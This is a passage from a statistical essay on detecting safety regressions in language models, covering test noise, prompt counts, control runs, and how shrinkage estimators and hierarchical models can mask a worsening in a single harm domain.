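Xu and colleagues then wrote a test with 50 requests in nine categories, including fraud, violence and self-harm, and collected four responses to each. They ran it three times on the same saved models, so only randomness in the responses could make the runs differ. The table shows the change in refusal rate in percentage points, with 95 percent confidence intervals where they kept enough data to calculate them. One model was trained on solutions that reached the correct answer, and the other on solutions that agreed with the majority of its own attempts.

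| Trained on | First run | Second run | Third run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | −5.0 | −1.0 (−8.5 to +6.5) | −0.5 (−6.8 to +5.8) |
| Majority solutions | −1.5 | −11.5 (−19.6 to −3.4) | −0.5 (−8.0 to +7.0) |

The ten-prompt result came from the model in the first row, and its 10-point fall mostly disappeared in the larger test. But the larger test probably produced a false alarm too. In the second run, the other model's refusal rate fell by a statistically significant 11.5 points, and neither of the other runs showed a fall close to that size. A team that had run the test only once could have published this result. Four independent tests with a 5 percent false-alarm rate have a 19 percent chance of at least one false alarm, so the result was not extraordinary.

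### Why 50 prompts were still too few

The larger test collected 200 responses from each model, four to each prompt. Xu and colleagues measured a design effect of 1.8 to 2.8, so the 200 responses gave about as much information as 70 to 110 independent ones. The standard error of a single refusal rate was 4.4 to 5.7 points, compared with 3.2 to 3.5 points if the grouping of responses by prompt is ignored.

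Treating grouped responses as independent can cause false alarms. If a developer did this when comparing two equally safe versions on different sets of prompts, design effects of this size would raise the false-alarm rate from 5 percent to between 14 and 24 percent.

Xu and colleagues used the same prompts before and after training, which makes the estimated change somewhat more precise. The intervals in the table imply a standard error of 3.2 to 4.1 points for that change. The smallest change the test could detect with 80 percent power is 2.8 standard errors, or roughly 9 to 12 points, so it could barely detect the 10-point fall it was meant to check.

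For this reason, Xu and colleagues conclude only that any change in refusals is smaller than about 11 points, not that self-training left refusals intact. Even that is slightly too strong, since the test would miss a real change of that size one time in five. The three runs for the second model give a similar limit, though. Their average fall is 4.5 points, with a standard error of about 4 points, so a real fall of up to about 12 points remains plausible. The scoring adds some doubt too, because it counted a response as a refusal only if a standard refusal phrase appeared near the beginning.

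### More prompts or more responses

Miller gives a formula for the variance of an average score with n prompts and K responses to each:

variance = ( B + W/K ) / n

B is the variance in the true unsafe rate across prompts, and W is the average variance between responses to the same prompt. Adding responses per prompt reduces only the second term, while adding prompts reduces both.

For example, suppose 5 percent of the prompts in a domain always produce an unsafe response, 10 percent do so half the time and the rest never do. The overall unsafe rate is then 10 percent, B is 0.065 and W is 0.025.

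| Prompts | Responses per prompt | Total responses | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 4.2 points |
| 50 | 4 | 200 | 3.8 points |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 2.1 points |
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 3.6 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.9 points |

Even with unlimited responses to the same 50 prompts, the standard error would be 3.6 points. A test with ten prompts would have a 60 percent chance of including none of the prompts that always fail, in which case collecting more responses would never reveal them.

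Repeated responses are more useful in a paired comparison. There, the variance in how much each prompt's unsafe rate has changed replaces B, and it is often much smaller. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that in such comparisons the randomness of the answers usually contributes more noise than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, pairing the results and averaging many answers per problem reduced the smallest significant difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

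Random variation in the responses also seems to have caused the false alarm in the refusal test, since all three runs used the same prompts. More responses per prompt would have made those results steadier. However, Xu and colleagues argue that the number of prompts has to grow, and the formula supports this. For a fixed total number of responses, spreading them over more prompts never increases the variance and usually reduces it.

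Using more prompts, rather than more responses per prompt, helps most when a regression affects only certain kinds of request. The refusal test had five or six prompts per category, so collecting hundreds of responses to each would have measured those prompts very precisely but given little information about the category. The practical difficulty is that good prompts cost more to produce than responses. All the runs of the refusal test and a general-knowledge test together accounted for about $2 of the study's $3,171 cost.

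### Testing a model that has not changed

An evaluator can measure the noise by testing an unchanged model twice. Xu and colleagues put a copy of Qwen3-8B through the same steps as the trained models, except the training. Any change in its results had to come from the measurement, so they gave weight to a change in a trained model's results only if it was larger.

They did this first with 200 maths problems, one answer to each, and the temperature set to zero. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its next word, and at zero it should always choose the most likely one. But the untrained model got nine problems wrong that it had previously got right, and six right that it had previously got wrong. Someone who took these results at face value would have concluded that it had lost more abilities than it gained. In total, 15 of the 200 verdicts changed, or 7.5 percent. In two repeats,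 8.0 and 4.5 percent changed.

Most of these changes came from batching, in which a server processes several requests together. The composition of the batch affects the order in which the computer adds numbers, which affects how it rounds the results. When two possible next words are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and everything after that word may differ. In one geometry problem, the two responses were identical for 1,523 characters, but one ended with the correct answer of 180 and the other with 120.

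Xu and colleagues tested this explanation by sending the same problems either 64 at a time or one by one. Sending them one by one reduced the number of changed verdicts from 16 to 4 out of 200 (p = 0.005), so batching explained about three-quarters of the changes. Other customers' requests on the same server, which Xu and colleagues could not control, may have caused the remaining four.

Judging each problem by 128 answers instead of one nearly eliminated the false changes. On a set of 1,163 problems that the model solved about half the time, 18.9 percent of single-answer verdicts changed between two tests of the untrained model, compared with 0.8 percent of verdicts based on 128 answers.

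A single control run may underestimate the noise. One comparison on the 1,163 problems showed 5 apparent losses in the untrained model, but when Xu and colleagues gave the control as many rounds of testing as the trained models, the typical number rose to 8. The two self-trained models had lost 106 and 88 problems, which were clearly real losses, so this kind of control can confirm a decline as well as expose a false one.

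Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* applies a similar control to safety questions. Kaplan tested 40 model configurations twice on each of three sets of questions. The confidence interval for the difference between the two runs excluded zero in 3 of the 120 comparisons, fewer than the expected 5 percent. If a developer's own control produced false alarms in much more than 5 percent of comparisons, the developer would know that its error bars were too narrow.

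### Refusals that change from run to run

Verdicts on harmful requests are unstable too. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open-weight models, 20 times each across four temperatures. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response agreed with the majority verdict of all 20 only 92.5 percent of the time. Agreement with the majority of five responses at the same temperature was 98.7 percent at temperature 0 and 90.3 percent at temperature 1. These figures slightly overstate agreement because the single response is itself counted in the majority.

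Errors in opposite directions partly cancel, so an error in 7.5 percent of verdicts shifts the overall unsafe rate by less than 7.5 points. But the errors add random changes to a comparison of two versions, which makes a real decline harder to detect with McNemar's test. Some of the instability comes from the grader. Qwen 2.5 7B gave an identical response five times to 154 of the prompts, and for nine of these the grader's verdicts differed.

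The instability was concentrated in certain domains. Larsen called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 verdicts agreed. For Llama, 89 percent of the 112 copyright prompts were unstable, but none of the 15 self-harm prompts were. Repeating each prompt would make a copyright score more precise but would barely improve the self-harm score, which needs more prompts.

*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) found that failures were concentrated in a few prompts. Four models each answered about 225 prompts three times, and 14.4 percent of the responses failed. If every prompt had been equally likely to cause a failure, about 63 percent of the prompt-model pairs would have had no failures. Instead, 81.7 percent had none, and several prompts failed all three times. A small test's score therefore depends heavily on how many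 failure-prone prompts it happens to include.

Broadwater concludes that taking only a few responses per prompt systematically underestimates risk. This is true of the number of prompts that can fail, since a prompt that fails 5 percent of the time will pass three attempts in a row 86 percent of the time. But even one response per prompt gives an unbiased estimate of the average failure rate.

Training adds another source of variation. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same models repeatedly on the same data, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices during training. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model complied with either 73 or 82 percent of harmful requests, depending on the seed. A developer checking one finished model can ignore this variation because users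 will receive that model, but one trained model is not enough to show that a training method preserves safety.

### Missed regressions and exaggerated ones

A weak test misses most small regressions and exaggerates the ones it detects. Suppose a new version's true refusal rate has fallen by 3 points, and the test has a standard error of 4 points, about the same as the 50-prompt refusal test. A measured fall is statistically significant only if it is at least 7.8 points, so the test can detect this regression only when chance makes it look more than twice its real size.

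| Prompts, with four responses each | Standard error of the change | Chance of a significant fall | Average size of the significant falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 points | 11% | 9.8 points |
| 200 | 2 points | 32% | 5.2 points |
| 800 | 1 point | 85% | 3.3 points |

A larger share of the regressions that weak tests report will also be false. Suppose a developer makes 100 such comparisons, and ten of them involve a real fall of 3 points. With 50 prompts each, it should expect to detect about one of the ten and to get about two false alarms, because 2.5 percent of the 90 unchanged comparisons will show a significant fall. With 800 prompts, it would still get about two false alarms but would detect eight or nine of the real falls.

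In Kaplan's experiments, the set of 35 harmful requests could reliably detect only changes of 11 to 23 percentage points. After fine-tuning on correct medical advice, one model's refusal rate fell from 87 to 79 percent. The test could not distinguish this drop from noise, even though earlier research had found that harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals.

The exaggerated result came from a small pilot study, in which fine-tuning on harmful medical advice reduced the share of acceptable answers to questions about self-interest by about 18 percentage points. Kaplan chose this behaviour for further study partly because the fall was large. The fall was 12 points on newly written questions, with an interval of 8 to 17. The regression was real, but a developer who planned the follow-up test around a fall of 18 points would have used fewer than half the questions needed to detect a fall of 12.

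## Empirical Bayes: shrinking a domain's score toward the others

Empirical Bayes methods, a common way to apply shrinkage, use the scores themselves to estimate how far to move each one toward the value predicted from the other domains. This makes the scores more accurate on average, but it can make a seriously unsafe domain look almost normal.

### Stein's result

In 1956 the statistician Charles Stein showed that raw averages are not the best way to estimate several quantities at once. If there are at least three, another method has a smaller expected total squared error, whatever the true values are. The quantities don't even have to be related. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, explain the simple version that Stein published with Willard James in 1961:

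estimate = guess + [ 1 − (k − 2)/S ] × (score − guess)

Here k is the number of quantities, and S is the sum of the squared distances between the scores and the guess, measured in standard errors. When the scores lie close to the guess, S is small and the estimates move most of the way to it. As S grows, the estimates stay closer to the raw scores. The guess can be any value that does not depend on the scores. Efron and Morris instead use the average of the scores, which changes k − 2 to k − 3 and requires at least four quantities.

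They tried this on 18 baseball players who had each batted 45 times early in the 1970 season, using their batting averages (the share of at-bats that were hits) to predict their averages for the rest of the season. The formula gave each player's own average a weight of 21 percent and the group's average 79 percent. Compared with using each player's own average alone, this cut the total squared error by 71 percent and predicted more accurately for 15 of the 18 players.

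Roberto Clemente was one of the three exceptions. Efron and Morris wanted at least one extreme case, and Clemente's earlier seasons showed that he was an exceptionally good hitter. He had hit .400 so far that season, the formula predicted .290 for the rest of it, and he hit .346. The raw figure was .054 too high and the shrunk one .056 too low. In baseball these two mistakes are about equally bad, but in a safety test underestimating a danger is usually worse than overestimating it.

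Stein's result applies only to the total error. For a single quantity, the shrunken score's expected squared error can be as much as k/4 times that of the raw score, or five times with 20 domains.

Shrinkage can also change which domain looks worst. Efron and Morris applied a version of shrinkage for unequal samples to toxoplasmosis infections in 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest measured rate had 29 percent more infections than expected for the ages of its residents. Shrinkage reduced this to 3.5 percent and moved the city from first place to twelfth, because its measured rate was so imprecise. A safety domain with few prompts could similarly drop down a list of problems. Shrinkage doesn't change the order of the scores when they are all equally precise.

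### The formula for language-model tests

Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, adapted empirical Bayes to language-model benchmarks, where some topics have only a handful of questions. Their estimate is a weighted average of a domain's own score and a prediction:

estimate = [ σ² / (σ² + A) ] × prediction + [ A / (σ² + A) ] × own score

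The prediction comes from a regression fitted to the scores of many domains. The regression uses the subject matter of the questions, the language model's confidence in its answers, and which language model is being tested. σ² is the sampling variance of the domain's score, or the square of its standard error. For an unsafe rate p measured on n prompts, it is p(1 − p)/n. The term A is the variance of the true scores around their predictions.

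Nobody knows A in advance, so Fogliato and colleagues estimate it from the data:

A = average over all domains of [ (own score − prediction)² − σ² ], or zero if this is negative

Scores differ from their predictions partly because domains really differ and partly because of sampling error. Subtracting σ² is meant to leave only the real differences. Each domain's own score gets more weight when A is large, or when σ² is small because there are many prompts. If A is zero, that score gets no weight. Bayesian multilevel models, which the UK AI Security Institute and NIST have applied to AI tests, do the same kind of weighting within a single model.

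### What the method gained on benchmarks

Fogliato and colleagues tested the formula on four small open-weight models and more than a dozen datasets, most of them multiple-choice tests of knowledge or reasoning. They drew a small sample of questions from each dataset, estimated each topic's score, and compared the estimates with the scores on the full dataset. They repeated this 1,000 times.

On the multiple-choice tests, the shrunken scores had a mean squared error about 30 percent lower on average than the raw scores, and about 20 percent lower than the predictions alone. An evaluator would need about 43 percent more questions to get the same improvement over raw scores without shrinkage. The gain was smaller for topics with more questions. In a separate experiment with equal numbers of questions per topic, the error was typically 19 percent lower than with raw scores at ten questions per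 topic and 14 percent lower at 50.

The 95 percent intervals were about 20 percent narrower than those for raw scores, and most contained the true score at least 90 percent of the time. These figures are averages across all topics, and the method guarantees only average performance. With 20 domains, the intervals could contain the true score every time in 19 and never in the twentieth, and the average coverage would still be 95 percent.

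Raw scores did better than empirical Bayes on one set of tasks, the text-generation tasks in BIG-bench (a large collection of varied tests). The mean squared error was 0.0010 with raw scores and 0.0016 with empirical Bayes, so the typical error rose from about 3.2 to 4.0 percentage points. Most topics in BIG-bench are large, so the raw scores were already precise, while the predictions that empirical Bayes shrinks them toward were off by about 14 points. Even a little shrinkage toward predictions that poor can make the scores less accurate.

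In most of the experiments, the predictions differed between models but barely between tasks for the same model, so the formula mainly pulled each topic's score toward the model's average. That can work well for knowledge questions if a model performs about equally well on most topics, but a safety regression in one domain breaks this pattern.

### SureMap

*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) presents a related method for estimating how well a model works for small groups of people, such as women over 64 of one ethnic group. It combines information from overlapping categories, so the estimate for this group can also use the scores of other women, other people over 64 and other members of the ethnic group. A safety evaluator could do the same with languages and harm categories, using results for self-harm in other languages to improve the estimate for self-harm in Swahili.

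SureMap uses Stein's unbiased risk estimate, a formula that estimates the average squared error without needing the true values, to set how much it borrows from each category. On hospital and census data, it was more accurate than the other methods Khodak and colleagues tried, and small groups benefited most.

Another version also uses results for the same groups from other organisations that have tested the model. Khodak and colleagues tried it on an income-prediction model trained on Californian data and applied to 50 other states and territories. In a typical state, this version had half the error of raw scores, and it did worse than them in only two.

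Khodak and colleagues warn that shrinkage makes differences between groups look smaller than they are, which could lead to overly optimistic conclusions about fairness. They advise readers to look at confidence intervals as well as the estimates. The same bias makes the worst safety domain look more like the rest.

### Twenty domains, one of them much worse

Suppose a developer tests a new model on 20 domains with 50 prompts each. The true unsafe rate is 2 percent in 19 domains and 12 percent in the other, say extremism. To keep luck out of the example, let every measured score equal the true rate, which means one unsafe response in each of the 19 safe domains and six in extremism. The simplest prediction for every domain is the average of all 20:

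prediction = (19 × 2% + 12%) / 20 = 2.5%

The variance between the domains' true rates comes from their distances to this average, which are 0.5 points for the safe domains and 9.5 points for extremism:

A = (19 × 0.005² + 0.095²) / 20 = 0.000475

The sampling variance of the extremism score is much larger:

σ² = 0.12 × 0.88 / 50 = 0.002112

The weight on extremism's own score is therefore only 18 percent:

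0.000475 / (0.000475 + 0.002112) = 0.18

The other 82 percent goes to the prediction, and the estimate ends up near 4 percent:

0.18 × 12% + 0.82 × 2.5% = 4.2%

If the previous version had an unsafe rate of 2 percent in every domain, a 10-point rise in extremism would look like a rise of about 2 points. A developer who investigates only domains above 5 percent would not investigate extremism.

With 500 prompts per domain, the sampling variance is a tenth as large and most of the regression reappears.

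| | 50 prompts per domain | 500 prompts per domain |
|---|---|---|
| Own score for extremism | 12% | 12% |
| Prediction | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Variance between domains, A | 0.000475 | 0.000475 |
| Sampling variance, σ² | 0.002112 | 0.000211 |
| Weight on own score | 18% | 69% |
| Estimate | 4.2% | 9.1% |

Reporting an interval around the shrunk estimate doesn't solve the problem. With 50 prompts, the usual 95 percent interval from this model is 0.4 to 8.1 percent, which excludes the true rate of 12 percent. The Wilson interval for six unsafe responses in 50, which uses only the extremism prompts, is 5.6 to 23.8 percent.

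The calculation also assumes that the developer knows A. If the developer estimates A from the 20 scores, each based on 50 prompts, the result can be even worse. The average squared distance from the prediction is 0.000475, which is below the average sampling variance of 0.000478, so the formula sets A to zero and gives every domain an estimate of 2.5 percent. Real scores would vary more than these perfectly regular ones, so the estimate of A would usually be above zero, but it would be very imprecise.

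### Why the estimate is so low

The raw counts are already strong evidence that extremism differs from the other domains. A domain with a true unsafe rate of 2 percent would produce six or more unsafe responses in 50 only about once in 2,000 tests. Even with 20 such domains, the chance that at least one would do so is about 1 percent.

The formula misses this partly because it calculates σ² at the observed rate, and a rate of 12 percent has more than five times the sampling variance of a rate of 2 percent. The estimate for each safe domain therefore puts 55 percent of the weight on that domain's own score, while the estimate for extremism puts only 18 percent on its own. SureMap instead assumes the same variance per prompt in every group, which would raise the estimate for extremism to 7.2 percent in the same calculation.

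Each additional safe domain lowers the average and makes the domains look more alike, which reduces A. The next table shows the same calculation with one domain at 12 percent and all the others at 2 percent.

| Number of domains | Estimate for the bad domain, 50 prompts each | Estimate for the bad domain, 500 prompts each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.4% | 11.1% |
| 20 | 4.2% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 2.5% | 5.3% |

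A developer who added 80 safe domains to make the test more thorough would almost erase the extremism regression from the shrunk scores, even though the results for extremism had not changed.

The main cause is that the method is designed to minimise the average error across all domains. If the weights and the prediction stay fixed, the average expected squared error with 50 prompts is about 12 percent lower than with raw scores. It falls by more than two-thirds in the 19 safe domains but almost triples in extremism. A release decision depends much more on the extremism score than on whether a safe domain has a rate of 2.0 or 2.2 percent.

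Fogliato and colleagues recognise this limit. They advise evaluators who care about only some domains not to minimise the average error over all of them, and they warn against using the intervals carelessly to test individual domains. Koenker and Gu (2026), in *Robustifying Empirical Bayes*, likewise say that these methods can do well overall and still "fail spectacularly for some subpopulations or individuals".

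### Evidence from clinical trials

Medical statisticians face a similar problem when they ask whether a drug works equally well for men and women, or for older and younger patients. Each subgroup has few patients, so statisticians sometimes shrink its result toward the whole trial's result.

Wolbers, Vázquez Rabuñal and colleagues (2024), in *Using shrinkage methods to estimate treatment effects in overlapping subgroups*, simulated trials with 1,000 patients and 25 subgroups. They knew the drug's true effect in every subgroup because they had set it. Across six scenarios, the best shrinkage method reduced the typical error by 10 to 41 percent compared with separate estimates for each subgroup.

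The intervals were less reliable in subgroups where the drug's true effect differed from the overall effect. In the 29 subgroups where the difference was more than about 10 percent, the best method's 95 percent intervals contained the true effect 89 percent of the time on average and 78 percent in the worst case. For another method, which averages over several statistical models, the worst case was 35 percent. The intervals from the separate estimates contained the true effect at least 94 percent of the time in every subgroup.

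The damage to the estimates themselves was smaller. In those 29 subgroups, the best shrinkage method had about the same average error as the separate estimates (0.23 and 0.24 on the scale used in the simulations), but its largest error for any one subgroup was higher (0.43 compared with 0.34).

In *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation*, Wolbers, Pedrera Gómez and colleagues (2026) compared six shrinkage models on the case of a drug that works for most patients but has no effect in one subgroup. All six overestimated the drug's effect in that subgroup, and their intervals contained the true effect between 73 and 93 percent of the time, depending on the model.

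Yet the same models were better at finding the subgroup in which the drug failed. It had the worst estimate in 63 to 67 percent of the simulated trials with shrinkage and 51 percent without it. Shrinkage probably helped because it moves very small subgroups furthest, and these often have the worst raw result by chance. The subgroup with the failure contained 30 percent of the patients, so it was not one of the smallest. A safety regression in the domain with the fewest prompts might be harder to find after shrinkage, as the example of the 36 cities suggests. If every domain has the same number of prompts, shrinkage hardly changes their order, so it loses most of this advantage.

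The choice of method can change whether a treatment appears to help or harm a subgroup, as it did in the GALLIUM trial, which compared two treatments in 1,202 patients with a type of lymphoma. Overall, the rate of disease progression or death was about a third lower with the newer treatment. In low-risk patients it was 17 percent higher, but that estimate was based on only 40 events, and its interval ran from 37 percent lower to 119 percent higher. All six shrinkage models estimated a benefit for these patients, with rates 11 to 32 percent lower. The trial had too few low-risk patients to show which was right, but a reader who saw only the shrunk figures would not know that these patients' own results pointed toward harm.

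### The case for shrinkage

Without shrinkage, raw scores can produce frequent false alarms. If all 20 domains had a true unsafe rate of 2 percent and were tested on 50 prompts each, at least one domain's raw score would exceed 5 percent in about 80 percent of tests. The highest raw score would average 6.4 percent, and shrinkage would usually bring it close to 2 percent.

Raw scores also exaggerate problems in whichever domain looks worst. In the simulations of a drug that failed in one subgroup, Wolbers and colleagues examined the worst-looking subgroup in each trial. Its raw result made the drug look about a third worse than it really was, and the raw 95 percent interval contained the true effect only 81 percent of the time. Shrinkage greatly reduced the bias and raised coverage to 89 to 93 percent. Shrunk intervals can therefore be better for the subgroup that happens to look worst, even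 if they are worse for a subgroup that really is different.

These are good reasons to use shrinkage to get a realistic picture of all domains or to estimate how large a problem is, but weaker reasons to use it to decide whether there is a problem. A developer can also limit false alarms by setting a higher threshold for the raw counts. If it investigated any domain with at least five unsafe responses in 50, and all 20 domains had a true rate of 2 percent, about 6 percent of tests across the 20 domains would produce at least one false alarm. The same rule would catch a domain with a true rate of 12 percent about 73 percent of the time.

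### Limiting how far a score can move

The oldest repair is to limit how far shrinkage can move any single score. Efron and Morris call this a limited-translation estimator. Koenker and Gu give a formula for it, which works in units of the domain's standard error and measures the score x from the prediction:

estimate = [ A / (A + 1) ] × x, if x is no more than c(A + 1)

estimate = x − c, if x is larger

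Here c is the largest move allowed, and A is the variance between domains in the same units. Scores below the prediction follow the same rule in the other direction. Scores near the prediction shrink as usual, while scores farther away move toward it by exactly c standard errors.

Ordinary shrinkage had moved Clemente's score by 1.56 standard errors. When Efron and Morris limited the move to 0.68 standard errors, his predicted batting average rose from .290 to .351, close to the .346 he achieved. The limit kept 80 percent of the expected reduction in total error. It also reduced the largest possible expected squared error for any one player from 4.60 to 1.52 times that of the raw score.

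In the example with 20 domains, extremism's standard error is 4.6 points. A limit of 0.68 standard errors on shrinkage would raise the extremism estimate from 4.2 to 8.9 percent without changing the estimates for the safe domains.

The limit also reduces the correction to scores that are extreme only through luck. Another player, Thurman Munson, had hit .178 but went on to hit .316. Ordinary shrinkage gave an estimate of .244, while the limited version gave .218, which was further from the truth. In a safety test, a domain with a true unsafe rate of 2 percent that happened to produce four unsafe responses in 50 would still have an estimate of at least 5.4 percent. A developer who considers missed regressions worse than false alarms might accept such overestimates, and could apply the limit only when shrinkage makes a domain look safer.

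Koenker and Gu show that modern software can solve a more general version of the problem, where the goal is to minimise the average error while keeping the worst possible error for any single quantity below a chosen limit. In one of their examples, the limit is 1.67 times the expected squared error of the raw score, whereas the error of the ordinary Bayes estimate has no upper limit. Until recently, such rules were thought too hard to compute for most problems.

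### Heavy-tailed priors

A statistician can also change the assumption about how domains differ. The formula Fogliato and colleagues use comes from a model in which true scores follow a bell curve around their predictions. Very large differences from the predictions are extremely rare under a bell curve, so the model attributes most of an extreme score to noise. A heavy-tailed prior allows for a few large differences. The horseshoe prior, for example, does this while assuming that most differences are close to zero. It shrinks small differences strongly and leaves large, well-measured ones almost unchanged.

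This matches what a developer would expect if an update damaged one domain and left the rest unchanged. In the 2024 simulations, the best-performing method used a horseshoe prior. In the 2026 simulations, models that covered all subgroups at once picked out the subgroup without a benefit slightly more often with a horseshoe prior (65 percent of trials) than with a bell-curve prior (62 percent). The horseshoe intervals contained the true effect in that subgroup only 73 to 81 percent of the time. A heavy-tailed prior can avoid shrinking a large difference too much only if the data are precise enough to show that it is large, and data from 50 prompts often are not.

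### Shrinking toward the domain's earlier score

Some domains always have higher unsafe rates than others because their prompts are harder. A developer can allow for this by shrinking each domain's score toward its score for the previous version of the model. The closest tested example is the version of SureMap that shrinks a group's score toward other organisations' results for the same group. Nobody seems to have tested it on successive versions of a model.

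Shrinking a domain's new score toward its old one works well when the score is unusual but stable. If extremism had an unsafe rate of 12 percent in both versions, the estimate would stay at 12 percent, while shrinking toward the other domains would reduce it to 4.2 percent.

Using the earlier score helps much less with a sudden regression. If the old rate was 2 percent and scores typically change by about 3 points between versions, the estimate for the new version would be 5.0 percent. The earlier score hides the decline much as the other domains did. The effect would be stronger for a developer whose updates usually change scores very little, because A would be smaller. The earlier score is therefore more useful for describing how domains differ than for detecting a recent change in one of them.

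### Printing both figures

The simplest repair is to publish the raw and shrunk figures side by side. Wolbers and colleagues recommended this for clinical trials in 2024 and repeated the advice in 2026. For the example, a useful entry in a safety report would look like this:

| Domain | Unsafe responses | Raw rate (95% interval) | Shrunk rate | Weight on own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 6 of 50 | 12% (5.6–23.8%) | 4.2% | 18% |

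The last column shows that the average of all the domains gets 82 percent of the weight in the shrunk rate. The gap between the two rates is a reason to collect more extremism prompts, particularly when the raw count would be very unlikely in a safe domain. If the developer tests another 450 prompts and the unsafe rate stays at 12 percent, even the shrunk rate will be about 9 percent.

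## Hierarchical models from the UK AI Security Institute and NIST

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) have published methods that build shrinkage into a larger statistical model. Whether these methods would reveal a regression in one domain depends on whether the model includes a particular term, which is easy to leave out, and on how strongly the model shrinks that term.

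### Effects for versions, domains and prompts

Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, describe AISI's method, which they recommend especially for tests with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. It uses hierarchical (or multilevel) models, which split each result into several effects. For a safety test of two versions, a simple model would be:

log-odds of an unsafe response = average + version effect + domain effect + prompt effect

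The log-odds of a rate p is ln[p/(1 − p)], a scale that keeps every estimated rate between 0 and 100 percent. A rate of 2 percent is −3.9 on this scale, and 10 percent is −2.2. The model assumes that the domain effects follow a bell curve around zero with standard deviation σ, and that the prompt effects follow another with its own σ. A small σ means strong shrinkage. In a Bayesian model, the evaluator chooses a prior, or starting assumption, for each unknown, including σ.

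### HiBayES on coding, reasoning and agent tasks

In one example, Luettgau and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. Using HiBayES, they estimated its accuracy at 47 percent on coding (95 percent interval 44 to 49) and 84 percent on reasoning (83 to 85). Pooling all the questions would give about 78 percent, because most of them test reasoning. HiBayES instead puts overall performance midway between the two domains.

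Luettgau and colleagues argue that conventional error bars are too narrow, but they compare bars of one standard error with 95 percent intervals. The usual formula for a 95 percent interval gives 44 to 50 percent for coding and 83 to 85 percent for reasoning, almost the same as the HiBayES intervals. With this many questions, partial pooling changes very little. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same result in simulated data with 100 to 1,000 questions in each of four subdomains. In one comparison, the HiBayES estimate of the overall success rate was off by 1.28 percentage points, and the estimate from a model without pooling was off by 1.27.

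In an example closer to the small samples HiBayES is meant for, Luettgau and colleagues ran four models on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents, with ten attempts per task. More reasoning effort helped OpenAI's o3-mini at every level of difficulty, but it helped o1 only on easy and medium tasks. They found this difference because they estimated the effect of reasoning effort separately for each model at each level of difficulty. A single effect for all tasks would have hidden it. The analysis still drew on 11,650 attempts, so it doesn't show how well the method works when the whole test is small.

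### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the exact questions in a test, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all similar questions. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know its generalized accuracy, since users will not send the exact prompts in the test.

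NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, explains that the usual standard error gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but much wider intervals than necessary for benchmark accuracy. The difference between two models can therefore be statistically significant on the benchmark but not on the wider population of questions.

Keller and colleagues estimate generalized accuracy with generalized linear mixed models (GLMMs), the family that includes the model above. A mixed model estimates some effects freely and treats others as draws from a shared bell curve. They tested the method on simulated data and on results from 22 leading language models on three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. GLMMs gave estimates similar to plain averages, with narrower intervals. NIST adds that this holds when the model is well specified, and that GLMMs require more assumptions than averages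 do.

GLMMs also estimate the two kinds of variation in Miller's variance formula, between questions and between repeated answers to the same question. The tested models averaged about 83 percent on two tasks, one about tables of penguins and one about logical fallacies. Repeated answers to the same question were more consistent on the penguin task, but the penguin questions differed more from one another.

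### One change for every domain

The simple model above has one version effect, so it assumes that an update changes the log-odds by the same amount in every domain. It cannot represent an update after which extremism gets worse while the other domains improve.

The table shows what different models would estimate in the earlier ten-domain example if the counts from 100 prompts per domain exactly matched the true rates. For simplicity, the models do not shrink domain averages or include prompt effects.

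| Model | Extremism, old | Extremism, new | Each other domain, old | Each other domain, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured rates | 2.0% | 10.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Version and domain effects only | 6.1% | 5.9% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| With a version-by-domain effect, σ = 0.1 | 6.1% | 5.9% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| With a version-by-domain effect, σ = 0.5 | 4.7% | 7.3% | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| With a version-by-domain effect, σ = 1 | 3.3% | 8.7% | 1.9% | 1.1% |

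Without a version-by-domain effect, the model estimates that the new version is slightly safer on extremism. It correctly estimates that extremism has more unsafe responses than other domains, but divides them about equally between the two versions.

A larger regression also distorts the estimates for the other domains. If the new version had given 30 unsafe responses on extremism, the same model would estimate that the unsafe response rate rose from 11 to 21 percent on extremism and from 1 to 2 percent everywhere else, even though it actually halved in those other domains. A developer would see a broad decline in safety and might look for its cause in the wrong place.

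### Shrinking the term that matters

The remedy is to add a version-by-domain effect, which statisticians call an interaction:

log-odds = average + version + domain + prompt + version-by-domain effect

This lets one domain get worse on its own, but a hierarchical model also shrinks this effect toward zero, by an amount that depends on its σ (last three rows of the table). At σ = 0.1 the regression disappears as completely as it did without the term, and even at σ = 1 the estimated rise is 5.4 points instead of 8.

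The value of 0.1 is realistic, since most of the σ priors in Luettgau and colleagues' first two examples give about a 95 percent chance that σ is below 0.2. Here, the change in extremism differs from the change in the other domains by 2.4 on the log-odds scale, which is almost impossible under such a prior. The data can override the prior when there are thousands of questions, as they did for coding and reasoning, which are 1.8 apart, but mostly cannot with 100 prompts per domain. If σ stayed at 0.1, the developer would need 10,000 prompts per domain and version to get the estimates in the last row.

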